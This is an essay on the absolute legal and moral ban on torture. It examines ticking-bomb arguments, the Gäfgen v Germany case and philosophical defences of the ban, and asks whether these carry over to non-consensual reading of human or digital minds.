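# Ticking-bomb arguments, the absolute ban on torture, and reading minds to prevent catastrophe

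## Absolute rights, the ticking bomb and the reading of a suspected mind

International human rights law bans torture absolutely, so no state may torture anyone for any reason, even to save lives. Philosophers usually test this ban with the ticking-bomb case, a hypothetical in which torturing a captive is the only way to stop an imminent attack. A newer argument with a similar structure concludes that an authority may read a mind, human or digital, without its consent if the authority suspects it of designing a weapon that could end humanity. Decades of debate about the ticking bomb have produced many objections that can be tested against the newer argument. But those objections were developed for a practice that causes pain, and reading a mind may cause none.

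### Absolute, qualified and non-derogable rights

An absolute right is one that nobody may limit or weigh against other interests for any reason. Mavronicola (2012), in *What is an ‘absolute right’?*, starts from the philosopher Alan Gewirth's distinction between infringing, overriding and violating a right, which ordinary speech often treats as the same. A state *infringes* a right when it fails to fulfil the corresponding duty. It *overrides* the right if it has a sufficient justification for doing so, and otherwise *violates* it. No state can override an absolute right, so every infringement is a violation, and a court that finds an infringement need not consider the state's reasons.

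With most rights, a court has to ask whether a restriction is justified. Freedom of expression is a qualified right, so the law may limit it where the limit is necessary and proportionate. A libel judgment, for instance, lawfully protects a person's reputation by restricting what a newspaper may print.

Even an absolute right has a limited scope. Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the 1950 treaty applied by the European Court of Human Rights, bans torture and inhuman or degrading treatment. The Court's *Guide on Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025) says the ban is absolute whatever the person has done, even in the fight against terrorism. But judges apply it only to ill-treatment above a minimum level of severity, which they assess from circumstances such as how long the treatment lasted, what it did to the person, and sometimes the victim's age,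 sex and health. Mavronicola therefore separates specification, which is the question of what the right covers, from applicability, which is whether anything can displace the right once it covers the case. Circumstances matter a good deal to specification but cannot change the answer on applicability. Anyone who wants to read a suspect's mind has to begin with specification, because if an absolute right covers the reading, no number of lives saved can justify it, and if none does, the number of lives is open to argument.

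An obvious objection is that people also have a right to life. If the police hold a man they know helped kidnap a ten-year-old, and the child may be dying somewhere, the state has a duty to protect the child and a duty not to torture the man, and it looks as if one must be breached. Mavronicola answers that the duty to protect never included torture, only investigation, searching and questioning. The Strasbourg court reasoned the same way in Gäfgen v Germany, a real kidnapping case. A legal system can therefore contain an absolute right without contradicting itself, but it does not follow that the system has set the right limits on the duty to protect, which defenders of the ticking-bomb argument deny.

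“Non-derogable” is often confused with “absolute”, but it means something different. Derogation is a state's formal suspension of some treaty rights during a public emergency. Under Article 15 of the European Convention, a state may derogate in a war or other emergency “threatening the life of the nation”, but only as far as the situation strictly requires, and it must keep the Council of Europe informed. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023) reports that the Court accepted terrorism in Northern Ireland and the threat to the United Kingdom after September 11, 2001 as such emergencies. The Commission, which at the time examined complaints alongside the Court, rejected the claim of the Greek colonels who had seized power in 1967. A state cannot suspend a non-derogable right even in such an emergency. Article 15 lists four: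 the right to life, except for deaths from lawful acts of war, and the bans on torture and other ill-treatment, on slavery, and on punishment without law.

A right that states may not suspend, even in an emergency, is not necessarily absolute. The right to life is one such right, yet a police officer may lawfully kill if that much force is absolutely necessary to defend someone from violence, and this exception still applies during an emergency. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, made the general point in *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001), using religion as its example. No state may suspend article 18 of the Covenant, on freedom of thought, conscience and religion, but the article's third paragraph allows restrictions on how people manifest their beliefs. Whether a state may restrict a right is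 thus, in the Committee's words, “independent of the issue of derogability”, meaning whether the state may suspend it.

| Right | May a state limit it in ordinary times? | May a state suspend it in an emergency? |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of expression | Yes, where necessary and proportionate | Yes |
| Freedom to manifest a religion (Covenant) | Yes, on the grounds in article 18 | No |
| Life (European Convention) | Yes, by force that is absolutely necessary | No, except for deaths from lawful acts of war |
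| Freedom from torture | No | No |

Many official and scholarly texts blur this distinction. The European Union Agency for Asylum (EUAA), in *Which rights?*, says that non-derogable rights “are absolute”. Mavronicola herself comes close to equating the two, and she notes that the Strasbourg court's Grand Chamber once called the right to life absolute. The Committee is right, since the text of the treaties settles the matter. The difference also matters in practice, because showing that a right still applies in every emergency does not show that it can never be weighed against other considerations.

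For freedom from torture, the answer to both questions is no, although governments have begun to challenge the first answer. Strasbourg Observers (2026), a blog on the court's work, described an “arguably unprecedented” campaign by European states to rethink Article 3, including its absolute character, ahead of a political declaration due in May 2026.

### What the law means by torture

The standard definition of torture comes from article 1 of the *Convention against Torture* (1984), a United Nations treaty. Torture is severe physical or mental pain or suffering, inflicted intentionally and for a purpose, by a public official or with an official's instigation, consent or acquiescence. The first purpose listed is getting information or a confession from the victim or a third person, and the others include punishment, intimidation, coercion and discrimination. Pain that comes only from lawful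 sanctions does not count. An interrogator who inflicts severe pain on a captive to find a bomb therefore falls within the definition.

Under article 2(2), “no exceptional circumstances whatsoever” can justify torture, whether war, the threat of war, internal political instability or any other public emergency. Article 2(3) rules out the excuse of superior orders, and article 4 obliges every party to make torture a crime. A ticking-bomb exception in a party's national law would therefore breach the Convention.

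Article 2(2) mentions only torture, while cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment that falls short of torture appears separately, in article 16. The law professor Sanford Levinson suggested in January 2005 that this left states some room to suspend the ban on the lesser category. Claudio Grossman, a member of the committee that monitors the Convention, was in the audience and disagreed. Scheppele (2005), who reports the exchange in *Hypothetical Torture in the "War on Terrorism"*, thinks the committee as a whole has sided with Grossman. Article 3 of the European Convention has no such gap, because it bans both categories in one sentence. The distinction matters for mind reading because a procedure that causes no severe suffering could fall only under the lesser category, if it fell under either.

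### The ticking-bomb case

According to E-International Relations' *Is the Use of Torture Ever Morally Permissible?*, Jeremy Bentham set out the first ticking-bomb scenario, and Jean Lartéguy popularised it in the 1960s. In Charles Black's 1961 version, an atom bomb is somewhere in a city, the roads are closed, the trains have stopped, and the man who knows its location sits “grinning and silent” in a police station twenty miles away. Hall (2023), in *Torture & Ticking Bombs*, retells the philosopher Michael Walzer's 1973 version, in which a newly elected politician must decide whether to authorise the torture of a rebel leader who knows where several bombs are. Officials have used such cases too. An Argentine general defended the torture of the regime's opponents by citing the example of a bomb about to kill two hundred people in an apartment building, and Hall reports that Boris Johnson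 and Theresa May both invoked ticking bombs before a British parliamentary committee.

Scheppele describes how the argument usually runs. A terrorist has hidden a nuclear bomb in Manhattan that will go off within hours, and you have the terrorist in custody. Most people feel that they would torture the terrorist. They can then no longer say they would never torture, and the only question left is how many lives make it worthwhile. After that, any sufficiently frightening threat seems to justify torture. Of the writers Scheppele found using the example, all but Black ended up justifying torture in at least some cases.

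The public may be less easily swayed than this suggests. In a January 2005 Gallup poll of about a thousand American adults, which Scheppele cites, 59% said they would not approve of their government torturing known terrorists who knew details of future attacks. But the pollsters did not ask about a nuclear bomb set to explode within hours, so the result is little evidence of what people think about that extreme case.

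What makes the extreme case extreme is how much it takes for granted. The fullest inventory is in the Association for the Prevention of Torture's *Defusing the Ticking Bomb Scenario* (2007), a booklet from a Geneva organisation that opposes any exception to the ban. It has ten assumptions. Those that concern the facts of the emergency reduce to six stipulations:

1. The threat is real. An attack that will kill many people is coming, and soon.
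2. The captive is the right person, one of the perpetrators.
3. The captive knows what the authorities need to find out.
4. Torture will make the captive tell in time.
5. Nothing else will work: no other source, no gentler questioning, no evacuation.
6. The answer will stop the harm.

The Association's two remaining assumptions, that the torturer wants only to save lives and that the situation will rarely recur, concern the torturer and the institution behind the torturer. So does one that Scheppele adds, that “you” and the terrorist are alone in the world, with no state, policy or profession of interrogators. Hall reports that, in the philosopher Henry Shue's terms, the case *idealizes* by adding convenient facts, such as a captive who certainly knows, and *abstracts* by deleting inconvenient ones, such as the need for trained torturers.

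Philosophers discuss such an artificial case because its stipulations remove every practical doubt and isolate the moral question. If torture is still wrong with all six in place, its wrongness cannot depend on its being unreliable or on the police having the wrong man. Scheppele objects that a hypothetical is useful only to the extent that it resembles the decisions people actually face. Both views can be right because they concern different conclusions. One counterexample, however contrived, is enough to refute the claim that torture is wrong in every conceivable case, but supporting a law takes much more. Some theorists accept the counterexample and reject the law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records a position, going back to Tibor Machan in 1990, that torture can be morally justified in an extreme emergency though no state should ever legalise it. The Association treats the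 pure case as the hardest one and expects the realistic variants to be easier to answer, so it has its own reason to address the pure case.

### The inspection case

Now change the captive and the method. A digital mind is a mind that runs as software, whether an emulated human brain or an AI, and that may have moral claims of its own. In what can be called the inspection case, an authority is able to read such a mind without its consent, and suspects it of designing a weapon that could kill most people. The same six stipulations turn the suspicion into certainty:

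1. The threat is real. Someone is designing such a weapon and will soon be able to use it.
2. The authority has the right mind, the one doing the designing.
3. The mind contains what the authority needs to find out.
4. Reading will reveal it in time.
5. Nothing else will work.
6. What the authority learns will stop the harm.

The stakes are different: the extinction of humanity, where the ticking bomb threatens a city. So are the means, because reading need not hurt.

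Raising the stakes to human extinction strengthens the argument only for people who already think torture is permissible when it would save enough lives. Extinction would pass any threshold they might set, but an absolute right has no threshold. The treaty phrase “no exceptional circumstances whatsoever” rules out exceptions however large the threat. The drafters had “the life of the nation” in view when they wrote about emergencies, and they might have chosen different words if they had been considering the life of the species.

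The change of means matters more, because compelled mind reading may fall outside the legal definition of torture. This means obtaining the contents of a mind without its consent, by drugs, by measuring the brain or by direct access to its computation. Some of these methods are closer to torture than others. When the United States ratified the Convention against Torture, it recorded its own understanding that mental suffering means prolonged mental harm from certain causes, among them mind-altering substances or procedures “calculated to disrupt profoundly the senses or the personality”. A truth drug might meet that description, but copying a digital mind's memory without its noticing would not, so long as no lasting harm followed.

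If reading a mind wrongs it even when it causes no pain, the wrong must lie in something else. The usual candidate is a violation of the *forum internum*, the inner sphere of thought, conscience and belief, as distinct from their outward expression. *Absolute rights*, an Estonian guide to human rights, counts this sphere as absolute on the ground that the state cannot restrict or change what a person thinks. It is not obvious, though, that reading a thought restricts or changes it. The Covenant includes freedom of thought among its non-derogable rights, but the European Convention does not.

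Two of the six stipulations also apply differently in the new setting. The fifth is harder to grant, because an authority with enough access to read a digital mind could presumably also pause it, which would stop it from designing anything. The case therefore needs some further fact, such as an accomplice or a second copy that already has the plans. The third is easier to do without. Most people find it monstrous to torture someone to find out whether they know anything, even if they accept the pure ticking-bomb case. Reading a mind to find out whether it is guilty seems more like a search, which police routinely carry out on suspicion. This makes the inspection case easier to accept, but it also means that an authority could read a great many innocent minds.

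Which objections to torture, if any, also apply to reading a mind? And judging by how absolute rights have fared in real emergencies, what would happen to a rule against mind reading, or to an exception meant for only one case?

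## Gäfgen v Germany: a ban on torture that holds even to save a child

In autumn 2002, police in Frankfurt were holding a kidnapper who would not say where he had put an eleven-year-old boy. Their deputy chief ordered a detective to threaten the man with pain and to have it inflicted if the threat failed. Smet (2020), in *Gäfgen v. Germany*, calls this the closest real-life case to the ticking bomb, but notes that others contest the comparison. The fullest account is the 2010 judgment in *Gäfgen v. Germany* by the seventeen judges of the European Court of Human Rights' Grand Chamber.

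### The kidnapping and the threat

On 27 September 2002 Magnus Gäfgen, a law student, lured Jakob von Metzler, the youngest son of a Frankfurt banking family, into his flat by telling the boy that his sister had left a jacket there. Gäfgen suffocated him, left a note at the parents' home demanding a million euros, and hid the body under a jetty at a pond near Birstein, about an hour's drive away. In the note he promised that the parents would see their son again once the kidnappers had the money and were out of the country.

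Gäfgen collected the ransom at a tram station at about one in the morning on 30 September. The police watched him from then on and arrested him at Frankfurt airport that afternoon. In his flat they found half the money and a note about planning the crime. Gäfgen hinted that another kidnapper was holding the child. Late that night, after half an hour with a lawyer, he named two people who he said had hidden Jakob in a hut by a lake.

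Wolfgang Daschner, the deputy police chief, first ordered the use of force that evening and repeated the order twice the next morning. His heads of department, who were running the investigation, resisted each time and proposed instead to keep questioning Gäfgen and to confront him with Jakob's family. So early on 1 October Daschner gave the order to a detective, Ortwin Ennigkeit, who told Gäfgen that a specially trained officer was on his way by helicopter to cause him intolerable pain that would leave no trace. A police doctor had agreed to supervise. Daschner had also told another officer to obtain a "truth serum", and Ennigkeit warned Gäfgen that the police would give it to him.

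After about ten minutes Gäfgen told them where the body was. The police drove him to the pond, filmed him pointing out the place, and found Jakob under the jetty. On the way back Gäfgen confessed to killing the boy, who had been dead since the day he was taken.

Nobody carried out the threatened treatment or gave Gäfgen the serum. Gäfgen later alleged that Ennigkeit had also hit him and threatened him with sexual abuse, but the Strasbourg judges did not find either allegation proved beyond reasonable doubt. Daschner openly acknowledged the threat in a note for the police file written the same day. He wrote that he had believed that Jakob, if still alive, was in great danger from lack of food and the temperature outside. He said the threat was meant only to save the boy, not to help build a criminal case.

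### What the German courts decided

Gäfgen's trial opened in April 2003. The Frankfurt Regional Court refused to admit any of the confessions he had made to investigators, including those he made months after the threat, because nobody had told him that his first statements could not be used as evidence. But it admitted the physical evidence those statements had led to, such as the body, the autopsy results and the tyre tracks by the pond. The judges weighed the seriousness of the threat against the murder of a child and concluded that excluding this evidence would be disproportionate.

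Gäfgen confessed again on the second day of the trial, after the court had told him that he could stay silent and that his earlier statements could not be used as evidence. At the end of the trial, he admitted that he had intended from the start to kill the boy. The court sentenced him to life imprisonment and declared his guilt particularly grave.

The same court tried the officers and gave judgment on 20 December 2004. It rejected the necessity defence, a plea that an otherwise criminal act was the only way to avert a greater harm. The threat had violated human dignity, which article 1 of Germany's constitution declares inviolable, and the judges held that the protection of dignity allows no exceptions or balancing of interests. On that reasoning, it makes no difference how many lives are at risk or whether the police have tried everything else.

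It also did not help Daschner that he had been trying to rescue someone rather than gather evidence. Germany's code of criminal procedure forbids ill-treatment, drugs and hypnosis in questioning. According to Statewatch's *Legally regulated torture*, the ban also applies when police in Hesse, the state that includes Frankfurt, question people under their public-safety powers.

The court convicted Ennigkeit of coercion and Daschner of inciting him to it, but punished them lightly. It fined Ennigkeit 60 days at €60, or €3,600, and Daschner 90 days at €120, or €10,800. It suspended both fines, so neither man would pay unless he offended again during a probation period. *Is the Prohibition against Torture, Cruel, Inhuman and Degrading Treatment Really ‘Absolute’* (Greer, 2015) gives the maximum sentence as five years in prison. The mitigating factors were the officers' exhaustion, the pressure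 they were under, Daschner's openness and their sole aim of saving Jakob. The judges held it against Daschner that he had already given the order the evening before, which showed that he had not acted on impulse. He later became chief of the police headquarters for technology, logistics and administration.

### Why the Grand Chamber would not weigh the child's life

By the time the case reached the Grand Chamber, Germany had conceded that the threat breached Article 3. The government argued that Gäfgen could no longer claim to be a victim because German courts had acknowledged the breach and made up for it. A smaller chamber had accepted this argument in 2008 by six votes to one.

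In its judgment of 1 June 2010, the Grand Chamber accepted that the officers had acted to save a child, but held that their motive could not justify what they did, because Article 3 allows no “exceptions or justifying factors or balancing of interests”, whatever the suspect has done. Germany had pointed out that the Convention also obliges states to protect life. The judges agreed, but said this obligation does not extend to using means that Article 3 forbids.

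The European Court gave little argument for this beyond the text of the Convention and its own earlier decisions. Its judgment refers to a “philosophical basis” for the absolute right but does not explain what that is. The Frankfurt court had offered more of a reason by appealing to dignity.

After comparing Gäfgen's treatment with earlier cases, the Grand Chamber classified it as inhuman treatment that fell short of torture. It accepted that a threat of torture can itself be torture, since the fear of physical pain may cause severe mental suffering. Several facts counted against the police: the threat was premeditated and meant to extract information, and Gäfgen was in custody and apparently handcuffed. But the threat lasted about ten minutes, and although he must have felt considerable fear and anguish, he produced no medical evidence of lasting psychological harm.

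Greer finds this hard to reconcile with *Wainwright v United Kingdom*, a 2006 case in which prison staff strip-searched a mother and her disabled son in breach of their own rules. Both suffered long-term psychological damage, the son for at least four years, yet the Court held that the searches were not even degrading. The comparison is fair. It shows how much depends on the severity threshold, where judges have considerable discretion, but not that Article 3 has exceptions.

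The truth serum is the part of the episode closest to compelled mind reading, but it barely figured in the reasoning of the European Court of Human Rights. The Court mentioned it as something Daschner meant to use in carrying out his threat, and based its finding on the threat of intolerable pain. The Court therefore did not decide whether giving a suspect a drug that made him talk without hurting him would breach Article 3.

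### Punishment, evidence and a divided court

When officials deliberately ill-treat someone, the Court expects the state to investigate in a way that can lead to punishment, and to give the victim at least a real chance of compensation. The Grand Chamber found the German investigation prompt enough, but called the fines “almost token”, manifestly disproportionate to the breach and too light to deter other officers in a future crisis. It said that officers facing such charges should be suspended, and dismissed if convicted, so Daschner's new post raised “serious doubts” about how seriously the authorities had taken the matter. Gäfgen's request for legal aid to sue for compensation had also been pending for more than three years. The Grand Chamber therefore held, by eleven votes to six, that he was still a victim and that Germany had violated Article 3.

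The Grand Chamber also held, again by eleven votes to six, that Gäfgen's trial had been fair. The right to a fair trial, in Article 6 of the Convention, is not absolute. Under the Court's case law, a trial is automatically unfair if judges use a confession obtained through any breach of Article 3, or physical evidence obtained through torture. The Court had never settled what happens when physical evidence comes from inhuman treatment, which is why it mattered whether the threat counted as torture or inhuman treatment. The Grand Chamber said that physical evidence obtained through inhuman treatment makes a trial unfair only if the ill-treatment affected the conviction or sentence. In the Court's view, Gäfgen's conviction rested on his new confession in court, which he said he made out of remorse, and the trial judges had used the body and the tyre tracks only to check that it was true.

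Six judges dissented from each ruling and none dissented from both, so only five of the seventeen agreed with both. Judge Casadevall and five colleagues thought Germany had already done enough, because its courts had condemned the threat and convicted the officers. Casadevall asked whether Gäfgen's status as a victim should depend on the size of the officers' fines. Judge Rozakis and the other five thought the trial was unfair. Gäfgen had confessed in court immediately after losing his bid to exclude the physical evidence, and they did not believe the two events were unconnected. They also asked why the court had admitted the evidence if it had no bearing on the outcome.

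Three of the judges who thought the trial unfair, Tulkens, Ziemele and Bianku, also disagreed with the majority about how to remedy the breach. They doubted that heavier sentences would deter the police and thought the proper remedy was to exclude the evidence. Exclusion may well deter an officer who wants a conviction, but it is less likely to deter one who thinks a child is dying and, like Daschner, is willing to risk prosecution.

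None of the twenty-three judges Greer counts across the two Strasbourg hearings thought the threat was lawful. The judges disagreed about the consequences of the breach.

Gäfgen asked the Grand Chamber for no damages because he wanted a retrial, which he did not get. Greer reports that in 2011 a Frankfurt court ordered the state of Hesse to pay him just over €3,000 for the violation of his rights in custody.

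### Whether the child's right was also at stake

Greer, a professor of human rights at Bristol, writes that the case ended his belief in the absolute ban. His main criticism is that no judge considered Jakob's rights under Article 3. The Court has held that states must take reasonable steps to protect people, and children in particular, from ill-treatment by private individuals as well as by officials. Greer thinks it would plainly have been torture if Gäfgen had left the boy alive, tied up and gagged in the boot of a car in a locked garage. The police would then have faced two people with the same absolute right and could have protected only one person's right. He argues that in such a case the two rights cannot both be absolute, and one has to be an exception to the other.

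Greer would make an exception to the kidnapper's right, because the boy's suffering would be far worse than ten minutes of fear and the kidnapper caused the whole situation without any excuse. He adds that the police could lawfully shoot the kidnapper dead if he were standing over the boy with a gun and nothing else would free the child. Greer would allow only the threat of torture, and only if the suspect's involvement is beyond reasonable doubt, there is compelling evidence that he knows where the victim is, there is no reason to think the victim is dead, and every other reasonable option has failed. The officers would still stand trial, but could expect a lenient sentence or none. Greer calls the resulting ban "virtually" absolute, and he accepts that a rule with even one exception is not strictly absolute.

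Mavronicola (2017), in *Is the prohibition against torture and cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment absolute*, denies that the rights conflict. She argues that Gäfgen was the one who violated Jakob's right, and that the state's duty to protect the boy never extended to ill-treating a suspect, a point she had already made in 2012. She doubts that even Greer would let a victim's family sue the police for failing to torture someone. In an interview for *Torture can never be justified*, published by the Danish anti-torture organisation DIGNITY, she said, “There is no right to have someone tortured or ill-treated”.

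Greer tries to counter this reply by supposing that Gäfgen had been a police officer on duty. The state itself would then have been torturing the boy, so its duty not to torture would apply to both the boy and Gäfgen. Mavronicola answers that the state could still meet that duty in full if none of its officers tortured anyone. Only the duty to stop the rogue officer would remain, and like any duty to protect, it covers only lawful means.

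Smet takes a position between them. He sees a real clash, but between Gäfgen's right not to be ill-treated and Jakob's right to life, of which only the first is absolute. Greer replies that nobody has explained why the right to life should always come second, given that the police may kill to rescue a hostage.

Mavronicola's account of the law seems right. The police could meet both duties under the Convention by searching as hard as they could and leaving Gäfgen unharmed, so the duties never conflicted. But Greer is also right that somebody chose where the duty to protect should stop, and that the choice needs a reason. Mavronicola's own example of a limit is that the state need not give everyone a round-the-clock bodyguard, because of the cost and the intrusion on privacy. Those reasons don't explain why the police may not frighten a kidnapper for ten minutes, so the explanation has to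 come from what is wrong with ill-treating a prisoner.

She begins to offer one when discussing the hostage-taker, which she considers Greer's best case. In her view, proportionate force to stop an attack does not undermine the attacker's dignity, even if it causes terrible pain. She quotes the philosopher Jeremy Waldron on the difference between restraint and interrogation. Chaining a violent prisoner stops being degrading once there is a good reason for the chains. An interrogator who degrades a prisoner to make him talk cannot use the same justification, because he is relying on the degradation itself to get answers.

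The two also disagree about punishment. Greer argues that a ban is absolute only if the state severely punishes every breach, so he thinks the suspended fines amounted to a partial necessity defence. Mavronicola thinks the Grand Chamber may have gone too far in demanding heavier sentences. She says the absolute ban binds the state and can hold without exception even if the criminal law treats an individual officer with some leniency. Ambos, a criminal lawyer, argued similarly in 2008 that the ban must stay absolute in advance, but that an officer who breaks it in an extreme case need not always be criminally liable afterwards.

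In a 2018 rejoinder, Greer complained that his critics had ignored most of his arguments and that he had already dealt with the rest. Smet counted six articles on the case within a decade in the *Human Rights Law Review* alone. Judges have shown less interest. Smet looked at ten later Grand Chamber judgments that cited the case in connection with Article 3 and found relevant references in only five.

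### How closely the case fits the ticking bomb

Set against the six stipulations of the ticking-bomb case, the facts look like this:

| Stipulation | What the police had to go on | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| The threat is real | A ransom note promising the boy's return | Jakob was already dead |
| The captive is the right person | The ransom pick-up, the money and the plan in his flat | Yes |
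| He knows what they need | His part in the kidnapping | Yes |
| Ill-treatment will make him tell in time | A guess | The threat worked in about ten minutes, but days too late |
| Nothing else will work | Daschner's judgment, against that of his heads of department | Nobody knows |
| The answer will stop the harm | Hope that the boy was alive | No |

The case also differs from the ticking-bomb scenario in that one life was at stake, not hundreds or thousands, and the police threatened pain but did not inflict it. A defender of the ticking-bomb argument can still cite it as a real example of coercion quickly producing accurate information, since Gäfgen had lied for hours and told the truth under the threat. Mavronicola accepts that this can happen in rare cases.

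The fifth stipulation is the one the police could most easily have tested. Daschner wanted to use force within hours of the arrest, before his colleagues had tried the confrontation with the family. Greer reports that the legal philosopher David Luban thinks the police could also have offered Gäfgen immunity from prosecution for murder, and should have guessed from his silence that the boy was dead. Greer replies persuasively that a kidnapper who wants a ransom has some reason to keep his victim alive, and that the police could not responsibly assume the boy was dead. But Greer's own conditions count against Daschner on the confrontation and the immunity offer, because they require that every reasonable alternative has already failed.

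Strasbourg Observers' *Gäfgen v. Germany* (2010), a comment written a month after the judgment, concludes that the perfect ticking-bomb case does not exist. It points out that nothing the police did to Gäfgen could have saved the boy, because he was already dead. One case cannot prove such a general claim, and Greer is right that the boy, Jakob, might have been alive. But the Frankfurt police had the right man, with the ransom money and a plan of the crime in his flat, and they were still wrong about whether Jakob was alive. Reading Gäfgen's memory on the afternoon of his arrest would have corrected their mistake some hours sooner, but it would not have saved Jakob either.

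## Moral arguments that torture is wrong whatever is at stake

The simplest explanation of why torture is wrong is that it causes extreme suffering, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the detailed accounts of its wrongness all focus on this. But amounts of suffering can be compared, so anyone who objects to torture only because of the suffering has to weigh it against the suffering that torture might prevent. Charles Fried, a law professor who defends an absolute ban in *Heaven*, thinks giving the suffering enormous weight doesn't help, because a large enough benefit would still outweigh it. A defender of the ban has to find something else wrong with torture and explain why no benefit could outweigh that either.

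### Shue: attacking the defenceless

Most people think that soldiers may kill enemy soldiers, and killing someone seems worse than torturing him. In a 1978 essay, Henry Shue asks why, then, soldiers may not torture. He answers that an enemy in combat can fight back.

1. Even in war, it is wrong to attack someone who cannot defend himself.
2. A captive has already lost the fight and cannot defend himself.
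3. Giving in could take the place of self-defence only if the captive could end the torture by complying.
4. An innocent captive cannot comply, because he has nothing to tell and no way to prove it.
5. Torturing him is therefore wrong even by the standards that permit killing in war.

A captive who has the information his torturers want can end the torture by talking. Shue replies that a committed fighter can talk only by betraying his cause and his comrades, which is much worse than surrendering in battle. If a regime tortures a dissident to frighten others, nothing the dissident says will help him.

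Teaching notes from Pomona College contain a good objection. Soldiers may ambush or deceive an enemy who has no chance to respond, so killing him must be permissible because he poses a threat, not because he can fight back. The notes treat the torture victim as an intermediate case, since he is not himself a threat but may be taking part in something threatening. McMahan (2008), in *Torture in Principle and in Practice*, goes further. A terrorist who planted a bomb and will not say where it is has made it inevitable that either he or his victims will suffer, and McMahan thinks the terrorist has no grounds for complaint if he is the one who suffers.

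Shue's best reply is that the captive has stopped fighting and is now only refusing to help. This is persuasive if the captive only overheard the plan, but less so if he set the timer. The argument also depends mostly on the captive being innocent, whereas the ticking-bomb case stipulates that he is guilty and knows the answer. Fried reports that Shue conceded in 1978 that torture for information might in theory be justifiable, and relied on practical doubts to rule it out.

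### Sussman: making the victim betray himself

In *What's Wrong with Torture?* (2004), the philosopher David Sussman looks for a wrong that guilty captives suffer as well as innocent ones.

1. Pain and fear are part of a person's own will. Someone in agony wants it to stop, and the wanting is his.
2. A torturer uses these feelings to make the captive plead the torturer's case to himself.
3. The captive therefore experiences himself as powerless and, at the same time, as an accomplice in what is happening to him.
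4. Forcing a person to collude against himself is worse than using him without his consent, because it turns his capacity to choose against him.
5. Torture is therefore a distinctive wrong, and harder to justify than other violence that hurts as much.

Sussman thinks torture resembles rape more than it resembles the violence of war or policing. The political theorist Maureen Ramsay calls torture “an insult to agency” (*Maureen Ramsay on torture*).

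One objection is that the bomber *ought* to talk. If his conscience made him reveal the bomb, nobody would say he had betrayed himself, so it is unclear why it matters that pain made him do it. Sussman can reply that conscience works through reasons the bomber accepts, whereas pain would work just as well if the torturer wanted him to denounce his innocent sister. This reply shows that something is wrong with torture even when the captive is guilty and the information is vital.

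It does not show that this wrong is worse than death. The philosopher Moshe Halbertal pointed out to Fried that a torture victim is still alive afterwards, and asked who would not rather be tortured than killed. Mayerfeld (*In Defense of the Absolute Prohibition of Torture*, 2008) doubts that anyone is in a position to rank the two. Many people have feared torture more than death, and torturers often try to stop their victims from killing themselves. But even if torture is worse than killing, it does not follow that torture is always wrong. Sussman claims only that it needs a stronger justification than killing does.

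### Luban: one person's tyranny over another

Luban (2005) begins *Liberalism, Torture, and the Ticking Bomb* with an apparent inconsistency. American bombs in Afghanistan and Iraq crushed limbs and burned faces, injuries far more horrifying than any reported from the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, yet people find the abuse especially abhorrent. Luban thinks the relationship between torturer and victim explains why.

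1. A torturer inflicts pain deliberately and at close quarters, in order to isolate, terrify and humiliate the victim until his spirit breaks.
2. One person thereby gains total mastery over another, which Luban calls “tyranny in microcosm”.
3. Liberals, in the broad sense of people who believe in limited government and individual rights, hate that kind of mastery above all.
4. A liberal state that tortures is therefore doing what liberal government exists to prevent.

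Luban's historical evidence includes a rule in ancient Greece and Rome that slaves could testify in court only under torture. According to the historian Moses Finley, the rule marked the absolute difference in status between a slave and even the lowliest free man.

Luban raises the main objection himself. He lists five reasons why people have tortured: to enjoy a victory, to terrorise a population, to punish, to extract confessions and to gather intelligence. The first four suit a tyrant, but intelligence gathering aims to prevent future harm, and one can at least imagine a decent official who hates torturing and stops as soon as he has the answer.

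Luban considers this picture a dangerous delusion, chiefly because torture needs an institution with trained staff. Another objection concerns only the two people in the room. Even a reluctant interrogator relies on the captive believing he is completely helpless. In *Pain and Powerlessness*, Luban makes this helplessness central to his “communicative” definition of torture, under which the torturer uses severe suffering to communicate that the victim is totally subordinate to him. The interrogator communicates this even if his motive is good.

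If Luban is right, a liberal has a strong reason not to torture. But terrorists and kidnappers also dominate people, so someone who hates domination has a reason to stop them too.

### Waldron: the ban as an archetype

Jeremy Waldron's 2005 argument concerns what torture would do to the law.

1. Some legal rules matter beyond what they require, because lawyers and citizens use them to grasp the point of a whole area of law. Waldron calls such a rule an archetype. Habeas corpus, the right to have a court examine one's detention, is an archetype of the law's concern for liberty.
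2. The ban on torture is the archetype of a principle that even when the state uses force, it does not rule by brutality or by breaking people's will.
3. Judges and officials rely on this archetype when they apply lesser rules about police questioning, prisons and punishment.
4. A state that permitted torture, even rarely, would therefore weaken all those rules as well.

One of Waldron's examples is *Rochin v. California*, a 1952 case in which police had a suspect's stomach pumped to recover the drugs he had swallowed. The United States Supreme Court threw out the evidence because the method was “too close to the rack and the screw”. If the law allowed the rack in some cases, that comparison would no longer be enough to show that a method was unlawful.

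Fried objects that Waldron's argument is only about law, so it gives someone willing to sacrifice or risk the law no reason not to torture. Mendus (2012) similarly argues in *Professor Waldron Goes to Washington* that Waldron's case for absolutism depends either on religious conviction or on rule utilitarianism, the view that people should follow whichever rules do the most good overall. Waldron could answer that the law's refusal to brutalise people is valuable in itself. But something valuable in itself can still be worth giving up for something more valuable.

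Waldron has since lost some of his confidence. His *Desanctification of Law and the Problem of Absolutes* compares the International Covenant, under which no one shall be subjected to torture, with the American torture statute, which only defines an offence and sets a penalty. He once wrote that “we know what legal absolutes look like” and that moral philosophers could begin from them. An archetype helps only while people still recognise it as one, and he now thinks the law has no such models to offer, since courts balance nearly every right against something else.

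### How can a ban hold when so much is stacked against it?

In a 2012 lecture on moral absolutes, summarised in Opinio Juris' *Is Torture Always Wrong?*, Waldron traced what he considers the real difficulty for absolutists to Bentham. Bentham accepts the absolutist's most horrifying description of torture, then asks about a case in which one act of torture would prevent a hundred others just like it. If that one act is refused, everything that Shue, Sussman and Luban find wrong with torture happens a hundred times.

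Waldron offered five tentative replies. One, which suits believers, is to obey the prohibition and trust God with the consequences. Fried wants an argument that does not depend on religion. He points out that relying on a heaven where everything turns out well is a kind of “supernatural utilitarianism”. Elizabeth Anscombe, whom Waldron discusses in his later chapter, argued in the 1950s that the idea of moral obligation had made sense within a belief in divine law and had outlived that belief.

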